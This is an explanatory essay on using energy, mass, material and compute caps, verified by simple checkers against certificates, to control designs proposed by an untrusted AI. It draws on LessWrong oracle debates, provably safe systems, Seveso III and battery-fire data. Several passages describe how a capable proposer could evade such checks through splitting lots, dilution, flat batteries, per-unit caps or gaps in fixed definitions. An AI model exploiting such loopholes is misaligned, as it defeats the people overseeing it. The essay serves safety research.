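# Energy, mass, material and compute limits as checkable constraints on designs proposed by AI

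## Why one would limit the energy and materials of an AI's designs

A resource cap is a stated upper limit on the energy a proposed design can release, its mass, the amount of some material in it, or, for a program, the number of operations it performs. Several AI safety researchers have suggested that people could use designs from an AI system they do not trust if each came with evidence about what the design can do. Staying under a cap is one of the simplest things such evidence could show. The AI would have to show this before anyone built or ran the design.

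The proposed limits on energy and materials are meant for designs that people cannot judge by inspection. An engineer can tell what a water pump is for from its drawings, but would find this much harder with a machine that has a hundred thousand interacting parts. The AI that designed the machine may also have made mistakes or may pursue aims that its users do not share. The *proposer* is the AI system that produces the design, and it can be arbitrarily powerful and opaque. The *checker* is a far simpler procedure that people have good reason to trust, and it accepts or rejects the design. The proposer also supplies a *certificate*, which is data that lets the checker confirm a bound without redoing the search that found the design.

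Suppose the cap for a small pump is 12,000 joules of stored energy. The AI may have tried millions of layouts, but its certificate can be a short table showing that the battery holds at most 10,800 joules, the capacitor 12.5 and the spring 20. The checker adds these, gets 10,832.5 joules and accepts the design without evaluating why the layout is good. This works only if the entries are correct and someone has decided beforehand whether to count the heat that a plastic casing would release if it burned.

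A system gives up energy when it lifts a weight, heats water or drives a current. Lifting a 100-gram apple by one metre takes about one joule of energy. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy a 1,000-watt heater draws in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. The difference between energy and power matters for safety. A hundred kilowatt-hours will run that heater for a little over four days, but the same energy released within milliseconds matches the explosion of about 86 kilograms of TNT.

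Stored energy is energy that a system holds and can release later, as a charged battery, a wound spring or the water behind a dam does. Because energy is conserved, the energy that leaves a system cannot exceed what it held at the start plus what entered in the meantime:

E_out ≤ E_stored + E_in

When a spark starts a fire, the heat comes from chemical energy already stored in the fuel and the air. Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* gives this as an example of everyday experience that seems to contradict conservation of energy, because the heat was apparently not there before the spark.

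### The trouble with a list of harms

Forbidding harm directly would require someone to define harm or list its forms. A list of forbidden explosives, for example, would probably leave out flour, which can explode when dispersed in air as dust. Such gaps are more serious when the AI proposing designs is capable. In his essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) will search out routes to its goals other than the ones its makers had in mind. He added that moral categories lack natural boundaries of the kind that help in predicting the world. The gaps matter even if the AI has no malice, because any harmful design that passes the list is one that people did not think to forbid.

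Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, puts the point in terms of information theory. Let O stand for the truth about whether a case is harmful and S for the written specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about O before consulting the specification, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that for an external, ambiguous concept such as harm,

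I(O; S) < H(O) whenever H(O) > 0,

so that some uncertainty always remains. Young suggests the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a score for how well a specification captures the concept.

The theorem is weaker than it looks because its strict inequality assumes that no specification settles every question of harm, which is what a sceptic would dispute. For any pair of variables, mutual information never exceeds entropy, and the two are equal exactly when S completely determines O. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the gap between them is. But the premise is plausible, and Young's own example supports it, since medicine has worked on the meaning of harm for millennia and has no complete definition.

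A checker can apply a mass limit without a theory of harm. Two people who disagree about what is harmful can still put an object on a scale and read the same number. A checker can also add up a design's mass part by part, but can't judge harm that way, because two harmless components may well make a harmful whole. Energy adds up in nearly the same way as mass, as long as the sum includes whatever the parts could release by reacting with one another.

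The drawback of an energy cap is that energy is a poor measure of harm. Bringing a litre of water to the boil takes about 335,000 joules, while a bullet from a military rifle carries roughly 3,000. A cap high enough to allow a kettle would therefore also allow the energy of about a hundred rifle shots. At most, a cap can limit certain kinds of damage, and its usefulness depends on how low it can be set while still allowing useful designs.

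### The 100 kWh proposal

An early discussion of such a limit took place on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. On 27 January 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked its readers for ideas in a short post, *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* An oracle here is a superintelligent system that can act on the world only by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the same site, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky had already argued that an oracle might still be dangerous, because a system determined to answer correctly has a reason to acquire more computing power, and in the extreme could convert all the matter around it into computers.

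One commenter proposed starting the question itself with the limit "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy (gross, total)". The commenter couldn't think of a really dangerous attack that this would still allow, but expected to have missed some. Another participant listed thresholds for time, power, space, matter and computation, including one watt, one cubic foot, a billion operations and 10²⁷ atoms, which is about 20 kilograms of carbon. Somebody noted that a system would exceed the limit on atoms if it counted the sun as its indirect source of power.

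The 100 kWh limit had the same problem. One reply pointed out that energy is never used up but spreads into the surroundings, so the limit depends on where one draws the boundary around what counts as "consumed". The respondent thought that drawing it properly might be as hard as making an AI friendly in general, meaning giving it goals compatible with human ones. The proposal's author asked whether entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out, would work better. The respondent doubted it, because every simple rule they knew of either left trivial loopholes or counted against the AI a large part of all the energy its actions could ever affect, a vast amount that had little to do with the harm done. The respondent added that the idea had come up on the forum before and nobody had found a way around the problem.

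Another objection was that 100 kWh is too much, even if the accounting is accepted. That is enough energy to rearrange much of the world, or to create a new entity that does the remaining work with its own energy and brings back the answer. The reply was that the word "total" was meant to rule out such an entity. One commenter objected that every action would then exceed the limit, since any action, however small, eventually influences energy flows larger than 100 kWh. The commenter saw no clear line between such influence and deliberate manipulation.

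The last objection was that verifying that the answer used few resources itself takes resources, so one must also verify the verification, and so on without end. Someone replied that for many search techniques an upper bound is trivial to compute, which avoids the regress. This is correct. For example, a program that tries every string of 30 binary digits, and spends at most 1,000 operations on each, performs at most 2³⁰ × 1,000 operations, or about 1.1 trillion. On a computer that manages a billion operations per joule, that takes about 1,100 joules. Anyone can do this multiplication in a few seconds before the program starts, however long the search would run. But plenty of other programs have no bound that is so easy to compute.

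This is the only objection that the thread resolved. The 100 kWh limit applied to the energy the oracle used to work out an answer, so an oracle could have stayed within it and still produced the blueprint of a bomb. The thread did not discuss capping the designs instead. Such a cap limits the thing that the answer describes, which is closer to what people fear, and people can check the design at leisure before anything is built. The other two objections still apply, because people have to specify what the cap counts, and a device that meets it may still set larger forces to work.

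Participants in the thread also raised the other half of the later proposals, which is checking the AI's answers. One said that people must be able to check an answer even if they needed the AI to find it. Another advised asking for evidence with every answer, including a machine-checkable proof.

### Proof and physical law

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people should rely on mathematical proof for safety from advanced AI, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They start from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. They add provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices that provably meet their own specifications. One example is a graphics processor, the kind of chip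 that runs most AI, built to refuse any program without a valid proof. For the software, they write, such a chip would act like a law of physics, and a forbidden program could no more run on it than a perpetual motion machine could run in our universe.

The plan works only because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof may take enormous ingenuity or computing power. Checking it takes one pass through the finished string. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a formal system that can express essentially all of mainstream mathematics and has a proof-checker of about 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to read. They would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but never the proof-checker. They also want people to control the specification,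 with AI only assisting.

Their claim that this is the only path to controllable AI is harder to accept. They reason correctly that because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way. But when a proof does exist, it may be little better than a list of all the states, far too long to write down or check. A checker that requires proof will therefore reject some safe designs. This loss seems tolerable for caps, since the proposer can look for a design that is easier to prove things about.

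The specification is the bigger worry, because a proof shows only that a design meets it, and specifying "harmless" would again require a list of harms. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this and recommend starting with goals that are easier to state, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. A cap on energy or materials is even easier to state. For example, "this device never releases more than 12,000 joules" is an inequality, once somebody has decided what to count. The hard part is then relating the mathematical model to the physical device. Tegmark and Omohundro list this among their unsolved problems, since any formal model of a physical device is an approximation and somebody has to bound the error.

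Young would rather not depend on a definition of harm. If every such definition is incomplete, software that follows one will eventually meet a case it does not cover, and Young wants physical bounds on the machine's speed, force and reach to hold when that happens. The model is the circuit breaker, which trips at a certain current whatever the software is doing. Young presents this as work in progress, with no device built and no figures for what such bounds would prevent. The bounds are a backstop for machines already in operation, while a cap on a design applies the same idea earlier, when people can still reject the machine.

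*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) describes "Engineer AI", a system that can only create engineering devices, including computer programs. It is the closest scheme to a proposer that must justify its designs. With each device, it must deliver a tractable theory of that device, meaning one simple enough for people to derive general results from it. The theory and testing are used together to prove safety properties, and methods that involve no AI check the proofs. Worden calls this a guardrail at build time, in contrast to one that monitors a system while it runs.

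Testing alone would not be enough. Worden gives the example of a program that multiplies by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. It may pass 120 tests and fail on the next pair of numbers, because nothing connects the entries people tested with the rest. People can trust an ordinary calculator more because its makers can prove that its method works for every pair. Simple general facts of this kind make safety cases manageable. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it runs on rails and very rarely leaves them, so its engineers need not consider what it would do in a street or on a beach. An energy cap on an AI's design could similarly let people set aside every accident that needs more energy than the design can release.

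Worden also tried the idea on a small scale by asking several online AI services for a program that computes the area of a circle from the points where it crosses the two axes, and for an explanation of why the program is correct. Most of the answers were right, but some programs were wrong and some explanations did not match their programs. Such errors are tolerable if the answers are checked before they are used. For example, suppose a circle crosses the horizontal axis at 2 and 6 and the vertical axis at 2. A service that reports the centre as (4, 4) and the squared radius as 20 has supplied a certificate, because anyone can confirm that each of the three points lies at a squared distance of 4² + 2² = 20 from the centre. Since this check covers only one circle, a proof of the general formula is needed to cover them all, and Worden would have a proof-checker reject the AI's attempts until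 one is valid.

A circle is an easy case because the whole requirement fits in a sentence. For a device that people will use, Worden wants a proof that it is safe enough in the world, and accepts that this calls for a model of human society as well as of physics, which is a daunting research problem. A smaller proof, that the device holds less than 12,000 joules, needs physics and a list of parts but no model of human society. Whether it is worth demanding depends on whether people can state a cap exactly and verify it, first on paper and then on the finished object, against a proposer that may be trying to mislead them. It also depends on whether a design does less harm because it keeps to its cap, which is open to doubt because a spark of less than a joule can burn down a house.

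## What exactly the limit counts

Two engineers could apply a cap of "at most E joules" to the same machine and get answers that differ by a factor of several million. To prevent this, the cap must define where the machine ends, how long to measure it, whether to count the energy it holds or the energy that passes through it, and whether to include energy that nobody can extract. It must also state which faults it covers and whether it applies to one machine or to all copies together.

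Suppose an AI proposes a 20-kilogram robot that drives through pipes and looks for cracks. Its top speed is 1 metre per second, and its battery holds 1 kWh, which is 3.6 megajoules (MJ, millions of joules). At top speed its energy of motion is

½mv² = ½ × 20 × 1² = 10 joules,

about what it takes to lift a bag of sugar by a metre. The full battery holds 360,000 times as much. Someone who worries about bruised ankles would use the 10 joules, and someone who worries about fire would want at least the 3.6 MJ.

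### The energy balance

The *system boundary* is the surface in space, together with the interval in time, across which the checker counts energy and matter. For the robot, the surface could be its outer casing and the interval one working day. Conservation of energy then gives

E_out = E_start + E_in − E_end.

E_out is all the energy that leaves through the casing during the day, as work, heat, light, electric current or hot gas. E_start is the energy inside the casing in the morning, and E_in is the energy that enters during the day, such as through a charging cable or from flowing water that pushes the robot. E_end is the energy that remains in the evening. If the checker measures energy from the lowest state the contents can reach, E_end cannot fall below zero, so E_out never exceeds E_start + E_in.

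If nothing charges or pushes the robot during the day, E_in is zero and the battery can deliver at most 3.6 MJ. With one full charge each night, E_in is about 1,300 MJ over a year. The robot would pass the LessWrong proposal's 100 kWh limit after a hundred charges, without having become any more dangerous. A cap on throughput therefore means little without a stated time interval.

A cap on the energy held at the start avoids this problem, but the proposer could get around it by replacing the battery with a mains cable. The robot would then store almost no energy, yet at a steady 1,000 watts it would draw 3.6 MJ every hour. To cover both versions, the checker needs one limit on E_start and another on the rate at which energy can enter. A fuse in the cable could enforce the second limit.

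Some energy belongs jointly to the machine and its surroundings. If the robot falls down a five-metre manhole, it lands with about 980 joules, nearly a hundred times its energy of motion at top speed. This energy belongs in E_in if the boundary is drawn around the robot alone, because gravity then supplies it from outside, and in E_start if the boundary also includes the Earth. Both conventions work, but a checker that mixes them may count the fall twice or leave it out.

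The cap counts *extractable energy*, the most energy that can leave the system from a given state under any allowed inputs. Control theorists call this available storage, and engineers bound it from above with storage functions, which never rise faster than energy comes in. Counting all the energy inside the boundary would make the cap useless. Twenty kilograms of aluminium at room temperature hold about 3.4 MJ of heat, nearly as much as the battery, but this heat can't drive anything while the surroundings are equally warm. The robot's mass is equivalent to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ joules by E = mc².

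What the limit counts depends heavily on which inputs are allowed. If the only inputs are driving commands, the battery can discharge only through the motors and electronics. If driving a nail through the casing is also allowed, the chemistry of the cells matters too.

### When the battery burns

A lithium-ion cell that gets too hot can go into *thermal runaway*, in which heat speeds up chemical reactions that release more heat. *Advanced Technologies for Characterizing and Detecting Battery Thermal Failure* describes the process as self-sustaining until the reactive materials run out. The heat has two sources, which *Experimental and simulation investigation on suppressing thermal runaway in battery pack* writes as a sum:

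ΔH = ΔH_chem + ΔH_e,

where ΔH_e is the electrical energy that turns into heat and ΔH_chem is the heat from the reactions of the cell's materials. The number of kilowatt-hours on the label covers only the electrical part.

Willstrand, Pushp and colleagues (2025), in *A calorimeter for analyzing ejected and non-ejected heat*, measured the total heat in 17 tests. They clamped each cell in a copper block, drove a steel nail into it, and caught the ejected gas and particles in a water-jacketed pipe filled with nitrogen, so that nothing could burn in air. Fully charged cells released 1.0 to 1.5 times their stored electrical energy, which for the robot would be 3.6 to 5.4 MJ. At lower charge the ratio rose as high as 2.9, though the cells then stored less electrical energy.

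Earlier measurements were often lower because of where they drew the system boundary. Several research groups estimated the heat from the temperature of the cell's body, and some got only 0.4 to 0.9 times the electrical energy. Willstrand and colleagues doubt that such figures cover all the heat, because a cell typically has no electrical energy left after runaway. Their comparison tests indicate that the missing heat leaves with the ejected material. They also found that a large cell passed more heat to the copper block at 75% charge than at full charge, because a full cell ejects more of its hot contents. An engineer who wants to limit the heat reaching neighbouring cells therefore can't assume that a full battery is the worst case.

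In air, the ejected gases burn too. Larsson, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Toxic fluoride gas emissions from lithium-ion battery fires*, burned seven types of battery over a propane burner and subtracted the burner's heat. The batteries released between 17 and 75 kilojoules per watt-hour of capacity, or 5 to 21 times the electrical energy they could store. At that rate, the robot's battery would release 17 to 75 MJ. The oxygen for the fire comes from outside the casing, but the checker can assign all the heat to the battery and assume unlimited air.

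For each type, the total heat released was roughly the same whether the battery was full or empty. A proposer could therefore meet a cap on stored charge by specifying that the robot arrives with a flat battery, without reducing the total heat a fire could release. The fire would be less intense, however. Lithium cobalt oxide cells peaked at about 610 watts per watt-hour when full and 210 when empty, although the total heat differed by less than a tenth. Unlike a cap on the total energy released, a cap on the fire's peak power would therefore distinguish a full battery from an empty one.

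The heat released depends more on the type of cell than on its charge. The lithium cobalt oxide cells released 17 to 19 kilojoules per watt-hour, and one make of lithium iron phosphate cell released 66 to 75. Yet *Flammability of Lithium-Ion Batteries and the Possibility of a Major Accident* (Gajek, 2024) lists lithium iron phosphate as the chemistry with better thermal stability. A battery that is harder to set off may still release more heat once it burns, so an energy cap alone could lead a proposer to choose the cell that catches fire more easily.

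| What the cap counts | Energy |
|---|---|
| Motion at top speed | 10 J |
| Fall down a five-metre manhole | 980 J |
| Electrical charge of the full battery | 3.6 MJ |
| Thermal runaway without air, full battery (Willstrand and colleagues) | 3.6–5.4 MJ |
| Battery fire in air (Larsson and colleagues) | 17–75 MJ |
| Electricity taken in over a year | 1,300 MJ |
| Battery fires in a depot of 100 robots | 1,700–7,500 MJ |

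In a single robot, burning plastic may release even more energy than the battery fire. If two of the robot's 20 kilograms were polyethylene, a common plastic, burning them would add about 90 MJ. A complete specification could then read: "Within any 24 hours, from any state of charge and with no outside power supply, one robot releases at most 200 MJ through its outer surface, even if everything in it burns in unlimited air." A checker can test this against a parts list. But 200 MJ is 20 million times the robot's energy of motion, so this cap gives no protection against collisions. Those need a separate cap on speed or energy of motion.

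If thermal runaway can spread from one robot to the next in the depot, as it does between cells in a battery pack, the limit should count the energy stored in the whole row on the charging rack. A cap per robot also lets a proposer replace one forbidden machine with fifty permitted ones. A cap on all units together prevents this, but someone then has to know how many units exist, which is difficult if the machines can build copies of themselves.

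### Mass, materials and small lots

The same choices arise for mass. A limit of "at most 20 kilograms" doesn't specify whether the cable counts, or the mud the robot picks up on the way. A limit on materials also needs a rule for adding up different substances, since a kilogram of chlorine and a kilogram of petrol are not equally dangerous.

European regulators have had to solve this problem for chemical plants. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, is the current version of a law that followed a release of toxic dioxin at Seveso, Italy, on 10 July 1976. The directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Sites may exceed the directive's thresholds, but any site that reaches them must notify the authorities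 and plan for accidents. Above a higher set of thresholds, the operator must also submit a detailed safety report. The same method of counting would work equally well for a strict cap.

Each dangerous substance x has a threshold Q_x in tonnes. The operator divides the quantity q_x on the site by its threshold and adds the fractions. The directive applies if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1.

The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) gives the example of a company with 4 tonnes of ethylene oxide and 4 tonnes of propylene oxide. Each has a lower threshold of 5 tonnes, so neither reaches it alone, but their fractions of the threshold add up to 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6, so the directive applies. A cap on an AI's design could use the same rule by requiring the sum to stay below 1. The checker would need only a parts list, a table of thresholds and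 some division.

Operators calculate the sum separately for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards, so a site that scores 0.9 on each is outside the directive. The sum also has no term for substances that are more dangerous together than apart, such as a fuel and an oxidiser that react with each other. A checker for new designs would need an extra rule for such pairs, because a proposer could choose them deliberately.

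The directive applies the limit to the total held across "the whole location under the control of an operator", so splitting ten tonnes among ten sheds on one site makes no difference. Splitting it between two companies on neighbouring plots can keep each below the limit, because each site's stock is counted separately. The authorities must look for sites covered by the directive whose closeness makes an accident more likely or more serious, and make them exchange information, but they don't add the sites' stocks together.

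The limit applies to the largest amount present, or likely to be present, at any one moment. It caps how much a site holds, so thousands of tonnes may still pass through in a year. The Seveso Expert Group finds no exemption for exceeding a threshold briefly. It does exempt the fuel in parked aircraft, partly because aircraft stay on the ground for a limited time, but it counts the kerosene in an airport's storage tanks.

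As an exception, an operator may ignore a lot of up to 2% of the threshold if its location means it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site. The Seveso Expert Group reads this as applying to each lot separately, even if the site has more of the same substance in another place. Under a literal reading, a company could keep a hundred isolated lots of 100 kilograms of ethylene oxide, 10 tonnes in all, and count none of them. Human inspectors would probably object, but an automatic checker would pass the site unless it also limited the total of the ignored lots.

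Dilution is another way to avoid the limit. A mixture is treated like the pure substance while it stays within certain concentration limits, but stops counting once it is dilute enough to lose its hazard classification. This is sensible for waste water, but a machine could concentrate the substance again later. A cap on the grams of the substance, at any concentration, would be safer against a proposer who looks for such routes. The drawback is that this cap ignores the substance's form, which often affects the danger and which regulators have reason to consider. The lower threshold for ammonium nitrate, for instance, ranges from 10 tonnes for rejected material to 5,000 tonnes for some fertilisers.

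Two of the directive's rules would suit a checker well. If nobody knows how much explosive an object contains, the operator must treat the whole object as explosive, so missing information raises the amount counted. Operators must also count dangerous substances that could reasonably be foreseen to form if a process gets out of control. The robot's parts list contains no hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas, but Larsson and colleagues measured 20 to 200 milligrams of it per watt-hour in their battery fires, which would be 20 to 200 grams for the robot. At the higher rate, it would take 25,000 such robots to reach the lower threshold of 5 tonnes.

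Gajek suggests estimating the most hydrogen fluoride a battery can produce as two molecules for each unit of LiPF₆, the fluorine-containing salt in its electrolyte. Gajek expects this to be far too high, but it isn't a true upper limit because it assumes that the reaction stops at phosphoryl fluoride. According to Larsson and colleagues, phosphoryl fluoride can react further and form more hydrogen fluoride. Each unit of the salt contains six fluorine atoms, so a safe limit is six molecules per unit, plus one for each fluorine atom in the rest of the cell.

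### Who applies the definitions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and other researchers studying how to confine an oracle raised a deeper worry about rules that refer to physical things. Even a rule like "stay inside the box", which seems to require only geometry and no theory of human values, has to be applied through the AI's own understanding of the world. "Inside" has a definite meaning only within some theory of space, and a very capable AI may replace that theory with a better one. The old rule may then translate into the new theory in several ways, or in none, and nothing guarantees that the AI will settle on what its makers meant.

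The term "stored energy" already covers more than it once did. An engineer in 1890 would have counted the energy stored in a kilogram of uranium as the heat it gives off when it burns, about 5 MJ. A physicist today would add the energy from nuclear fission, which is about 80 million MJ for uranium-235.

This is a serious objection to a rule that the AI interprets. A cap on designs works differently, because the checker applies definitions that people fixed beforehand. Even if the AI changes its beliefs about the nature of space or argues that the definition is naive, the checker still multiplies the battery's capacity by 75 kilojoules per watt-hour and compares the result with the cap. The Seveso Expert Group deals with a similar argument from a human, a warehouse operator who claims that 16 of 20 tonnes of highly toxic material are merely in transit. The group answers that all 20 tonnes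 count, because the warehouse exists to store such goods and always holds that amount.

Fixed definitions can still be wrong. A checker built in 1890 could have applied its rules correctly and still passed the uranium, underestimating its energy by a factor of more than ten million. An AI that knew more physics than the checker's builders could exploit such a gap on purpose. The builders can reduce this risk by listing the materials and energy stores they understand and having the checker reject everything else, although it would then reject some useful designs too. For a pipe robot made of ordinary parts, unknown physics is a remote concern, and somebody is much more likely to have left out something well known.

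Seveso III has a gap of this kind for batteries. It applies to substances and mixtures, but European practice treats a battery as an "article", an object whose function depends more on its shape than on its chemical composition. In an answer published by the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, the Irish government concluded that the directive does not apply to battery storage systems. In January 2023, a fire involving about 12,000 lithium batteries broke out in a warehouse near Rouen, France, and spread to a neighbouring warehouse containing some 70,000 tyres. Gajek notes that the warehouses were not in an area classified under Seveso. Firefighters found no hydrogen fluoride in the air, and the authorities reported no danger to the public.

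Gajek doubts that the definition of an article fits batteries, and points out that the directive does count explosive articles. In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA has decided that lithium-ion batteries are not articles, because they can leak or break in foreseeable emergencies. The European Commission now describes the safety of battery and hydrogen storage as a critical concern. A checker that caps heat release avoids the dispute over categories, since a calorimeter gives the same reading however the law classifies the battery, but whoever writes the checker still has to think of testing the battery by burning it.

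## Bounds from physical law

Even a carefully defined cap is of little use unless someone can show that a design stays below it. A *physical-law bound* follows from a general law, such as conservation of energy, and holds whatever the details of the design. The most general such bound on energy can be calculated from the design's mass alone.

By Einstein's formula E = mc², a body at rest with mass m contains a total of mc² of energy, where c is the speed of light. That is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, so the 20-kilogram pipe robot contains 1.8 × 10¹⁸ joules. The robot can't give off more than this plus whatever energy enters it. Rainville, Thompson and colleagues tested the formula directly in *World Year of Physics*. A nucleus that captures a neutron emits gamma rays and ends up slightly lighter than the original nucleus and neutron combined. According to MIT News, one team measured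 the lost mass, and another found the energy of the gamma rays from how far a very pure silicon crystal deflected them. For isotopes of silicon and sulphur, the two results agreed to within 0.00004%.

The bound is true but useless as a safety limit. It equals the energy released by 430 million tonnes of TNT, and it is the same for the robot, a sack of potatoes and a nuclear weapon of equal mass. This is an extreme case of a *loose bound*, a true bound far above the value the device can reach.

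To release all this energy, the robot would have to destroy the protons and neutrons that make up nearly all of its mass. Antimatter would destroy them on contact, but protons don't seem to decay on their own. Physicists have looked for such decays in Super-Kamiokande, a large underground water tank in Japan, and *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) reports no significant sign of any. If protons can decay into a positron and an invisible particle, their lifetime for that decay is at least 1.7 × 10³³ years. The robot contains about 6 × 10²⁷ protons, so on average it would lose at most one this way about every 280,000 years.

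If a device does not destroy its protons and neutrons, it can only regroup them into different nuclei. Nuclei near iron are the most tightly bound, so the limit is set by turning pure hydrogen into iron, which would release slightly less than 1% of the hydrogen's mass-energy. Knowing that the robot contains no antimatter therefore lowers the bound on the energy it can release by a factor of about 100.

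### From materials to energy

Each further reduction in the bound requires another fact about the design, usually what it is made of. For nuclear fuels, Touran (2020) multiplies the energy of one fission by the number of atoms in a kilogram. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power* gives 200 million electronvolts (eV) for the fission of a uranium-235 nucleus, and one eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A kilogram contains 2.56 × 10²⁴ such nuclei, so it can release 8.2 × 10¹³ joules. The same calculation for the fusion of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, gives about four times as much energy per kilogram.

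| Process | Energy per kilogram (MJ) | Fact that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion of all mass | 90,000,000,000 | No antimatter |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 340,000,000 | No tritium |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 82,000,000 | Too little fissile material for a chain reaction |
| Hydrogen burning in air | 142 | No hydrogen fuel |
| Petrol or polyethylene burning in air | 46 | Nothing combustible, or no air |
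| TNT exploding | 4.2 | No explosives |
| Lithium-ion battery discharging | about 1 | No battery |
| Steel flywheel slowing down | up to 0.13 | No fast rotor |
| Steel spring unwinding | about 0.0003 | No loaded spring |

TNT ranks below plastic because its weight includes the oxygen it needs, while the table leaves out the weight of the air that plastic needs to burn. The largest drop below the first row is from fission to burning hydrogen, a factor of nearly 600,000. A checker can use the lower limit only if it knows which elements are present, so an energy cap depends on a materials cap.

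The figures for steel also depend on how much stress it can bear. A flywheel of any shape can store at most σ/ρ of energy per kilogram, where σ is the greatest stress the material withstands and ρ is its density. For steel that fails at a billion pascals and weighs 7,800 kilograms per cubic metre, this limit is 128,000 joules per kilogram. A spring of the same steel, stretched evenly to the same stress, stores σ²/(2Yρ) per kilogram, where Y is the steel's stiffness of 2 × 10¹¹ pascals. This comes to about 320 joules per kilogram.

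Elements are the natural thing to count in a materials cap because chemical reactions rearrange atoms but never turn one element into another. The grams of carbon inside the system boundary therefore change only when carbon crosses it. Reactions can create or destroy compounds inside the boundary, as when a battery fire produces hydrogen fluoride. The list of ingredients is also short. Nuclear reactions aside, everyday objects consist of electrons and roughly 254 kinds of stable nuclei, according to *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021).

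The checker can then bound the chemical energy by a weighted sum,

E_chem ≤ m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + m₃e₃ + …,

where m₁ is the mass of the first element and e₁ the most energy that a kilogram of it can release in air. To cover compounds that nobody has made yet, the checker can calculate each e as if the design held the element as separate atoms, since joining atoms into an ordinary molecule releases energy. A kilogram of separate hydrogen atoms would release 216 MJ on pairing up and another 142 MJ when the resulting gas burned, 358 MJ in all. The figure for carbon is about 92 MJ. Polyethylene is six-sevenths carbon by mass and one-seventh hydrogen, which gives a bound of about 130 MJ per kilogram.

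Polyethylene releases 46 MJ, so the bound is nearly three times too high, but it covers every molecule that an AI could build from carbon and hydrogen, as long as the atoms are electrically neutral and not in an excited state. Hydrogen has the highest value of any element, so under the same conditions no chemical reaction could release more than about 7,200 MJ from a 20-kilogram robot, which is 250 million times lower than the bound from mass alone.

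The specification in the previous section allowed the robot to release at most 200 MJ "even if everything in it burns". The battery may account for 75 MJ and two kilograms of polyethylene for another 93 MJ. If ten of the remaining kilograms are aluminium, they add 310 MJ, and the robot exceeds the limit. A solid aluminium frame is hard to set alight, but no conservation law prevents it from burning, and aluminium powder burns fiercely. The proposer would have to use a material that can't burn further, such as glass, or justify its claim with a model of how the frame behaves in a fire.

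If the robot's energy cap is read literally to include nuclear energy, a kilogram of mud on the wheels would put the robot over it. A kilogram of ordinary soil contains about 3 milligrams of uranium, which would release some 240 MJ if every atom split. The checker can safely ignore such traces because a chain reaction in uranium-235 needs several hundred grams even under favourable conditions. A materials cap of, say, one gram is therefore both achievable and safe.

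Counting the elements in a material doesn't show which forms of their nuclei are present. A long-lived excited state of hafnium-178 holds about 1,300 MJ per gram. A chemical test can't distinguish it from ordinary hafnium, but its gamma rays would reveal it.

Fusion is harder to rule out by restricting a robot's materials. The World Nuclear Association calls the fusion of deuterium with tritium the most readily feasible reaction. A checker can ban tritium, which occurs naturally only in traces, but can't sensibly ban deuterium, because all natural water contains it. A litre of seawater contains 0.03 grams of deuterium, in principle enough for more than 2,000 MJ. Ruling out deuterium fusion therefore requires showing that no part of the robot can reach the temperatures of around a hundred million degrees that fusion reactors need.

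### What can flow in

A cap on materials limits only what the robot holds at the start, so what it takes in later needs separate limits. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre above the atmosphere and less at the ground. A robot that intercepts sunlight over an area of A square metres takes in at most 1,360 × A watts, whatever its solar cells are made of. With an area of 0.3 square metres, it would receive at most about 35 MJ a day, even if the sun never set.

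The area must be the largest the design can ever present to the sun. Twenty kilograms of foil at 10 grams per square metre would unfold to 2,000 square metres and collect up to 2.7 million watts. The area also includes any mirrors that other machines point at the robot. The rule works for sunlight because the wavelength of sunlight is tiny compared with the robot. A small antenna can draw radio waves from an area larger than itself, so radio needs a different formula.

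Some energy inflows are too small to matter. *Testing spontaneous collapse through bulk heating experiments* (2018) puts the heating from cosmic rays and natural radioactivity at about 10⁻¹⁰ watts per kilogram. For the robot, this comes to 0.06 joules a year.

Heat from the surroundings is a much larger inflow. At 20 °C, the walls of a pipe radiate about 420 watts onto each square metre of the robot's casing, or 36 MJ a day, and the casing radiates the same amount back. A cap on heat should count only the difference between the two, because otherwise the robot would use up part of its allowance even when idle.

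The second law of thermodynamics prevents the robot from running on this heat. As van der Schaft and Jeltsema (2020), in *Limits to Energy Conversion*, put it, no system can keep turning heat into work if its only heat source stays at one temperature. With two temperatures it can, up to a limit. Suppose that in each cycle an engine takes in heat Q_h at temperature T_h and gives off heat Q_c at a lower temperature T_c, both temperatures in kelvins. The second law requires

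Q_h/T_h − Q_c/T_c ≤ 0.

The work W is the difference Q_h − Q_c, and substituting the smallest permitted Q_c gives

W ≤ Q_h × (1 − T_c/T_h).

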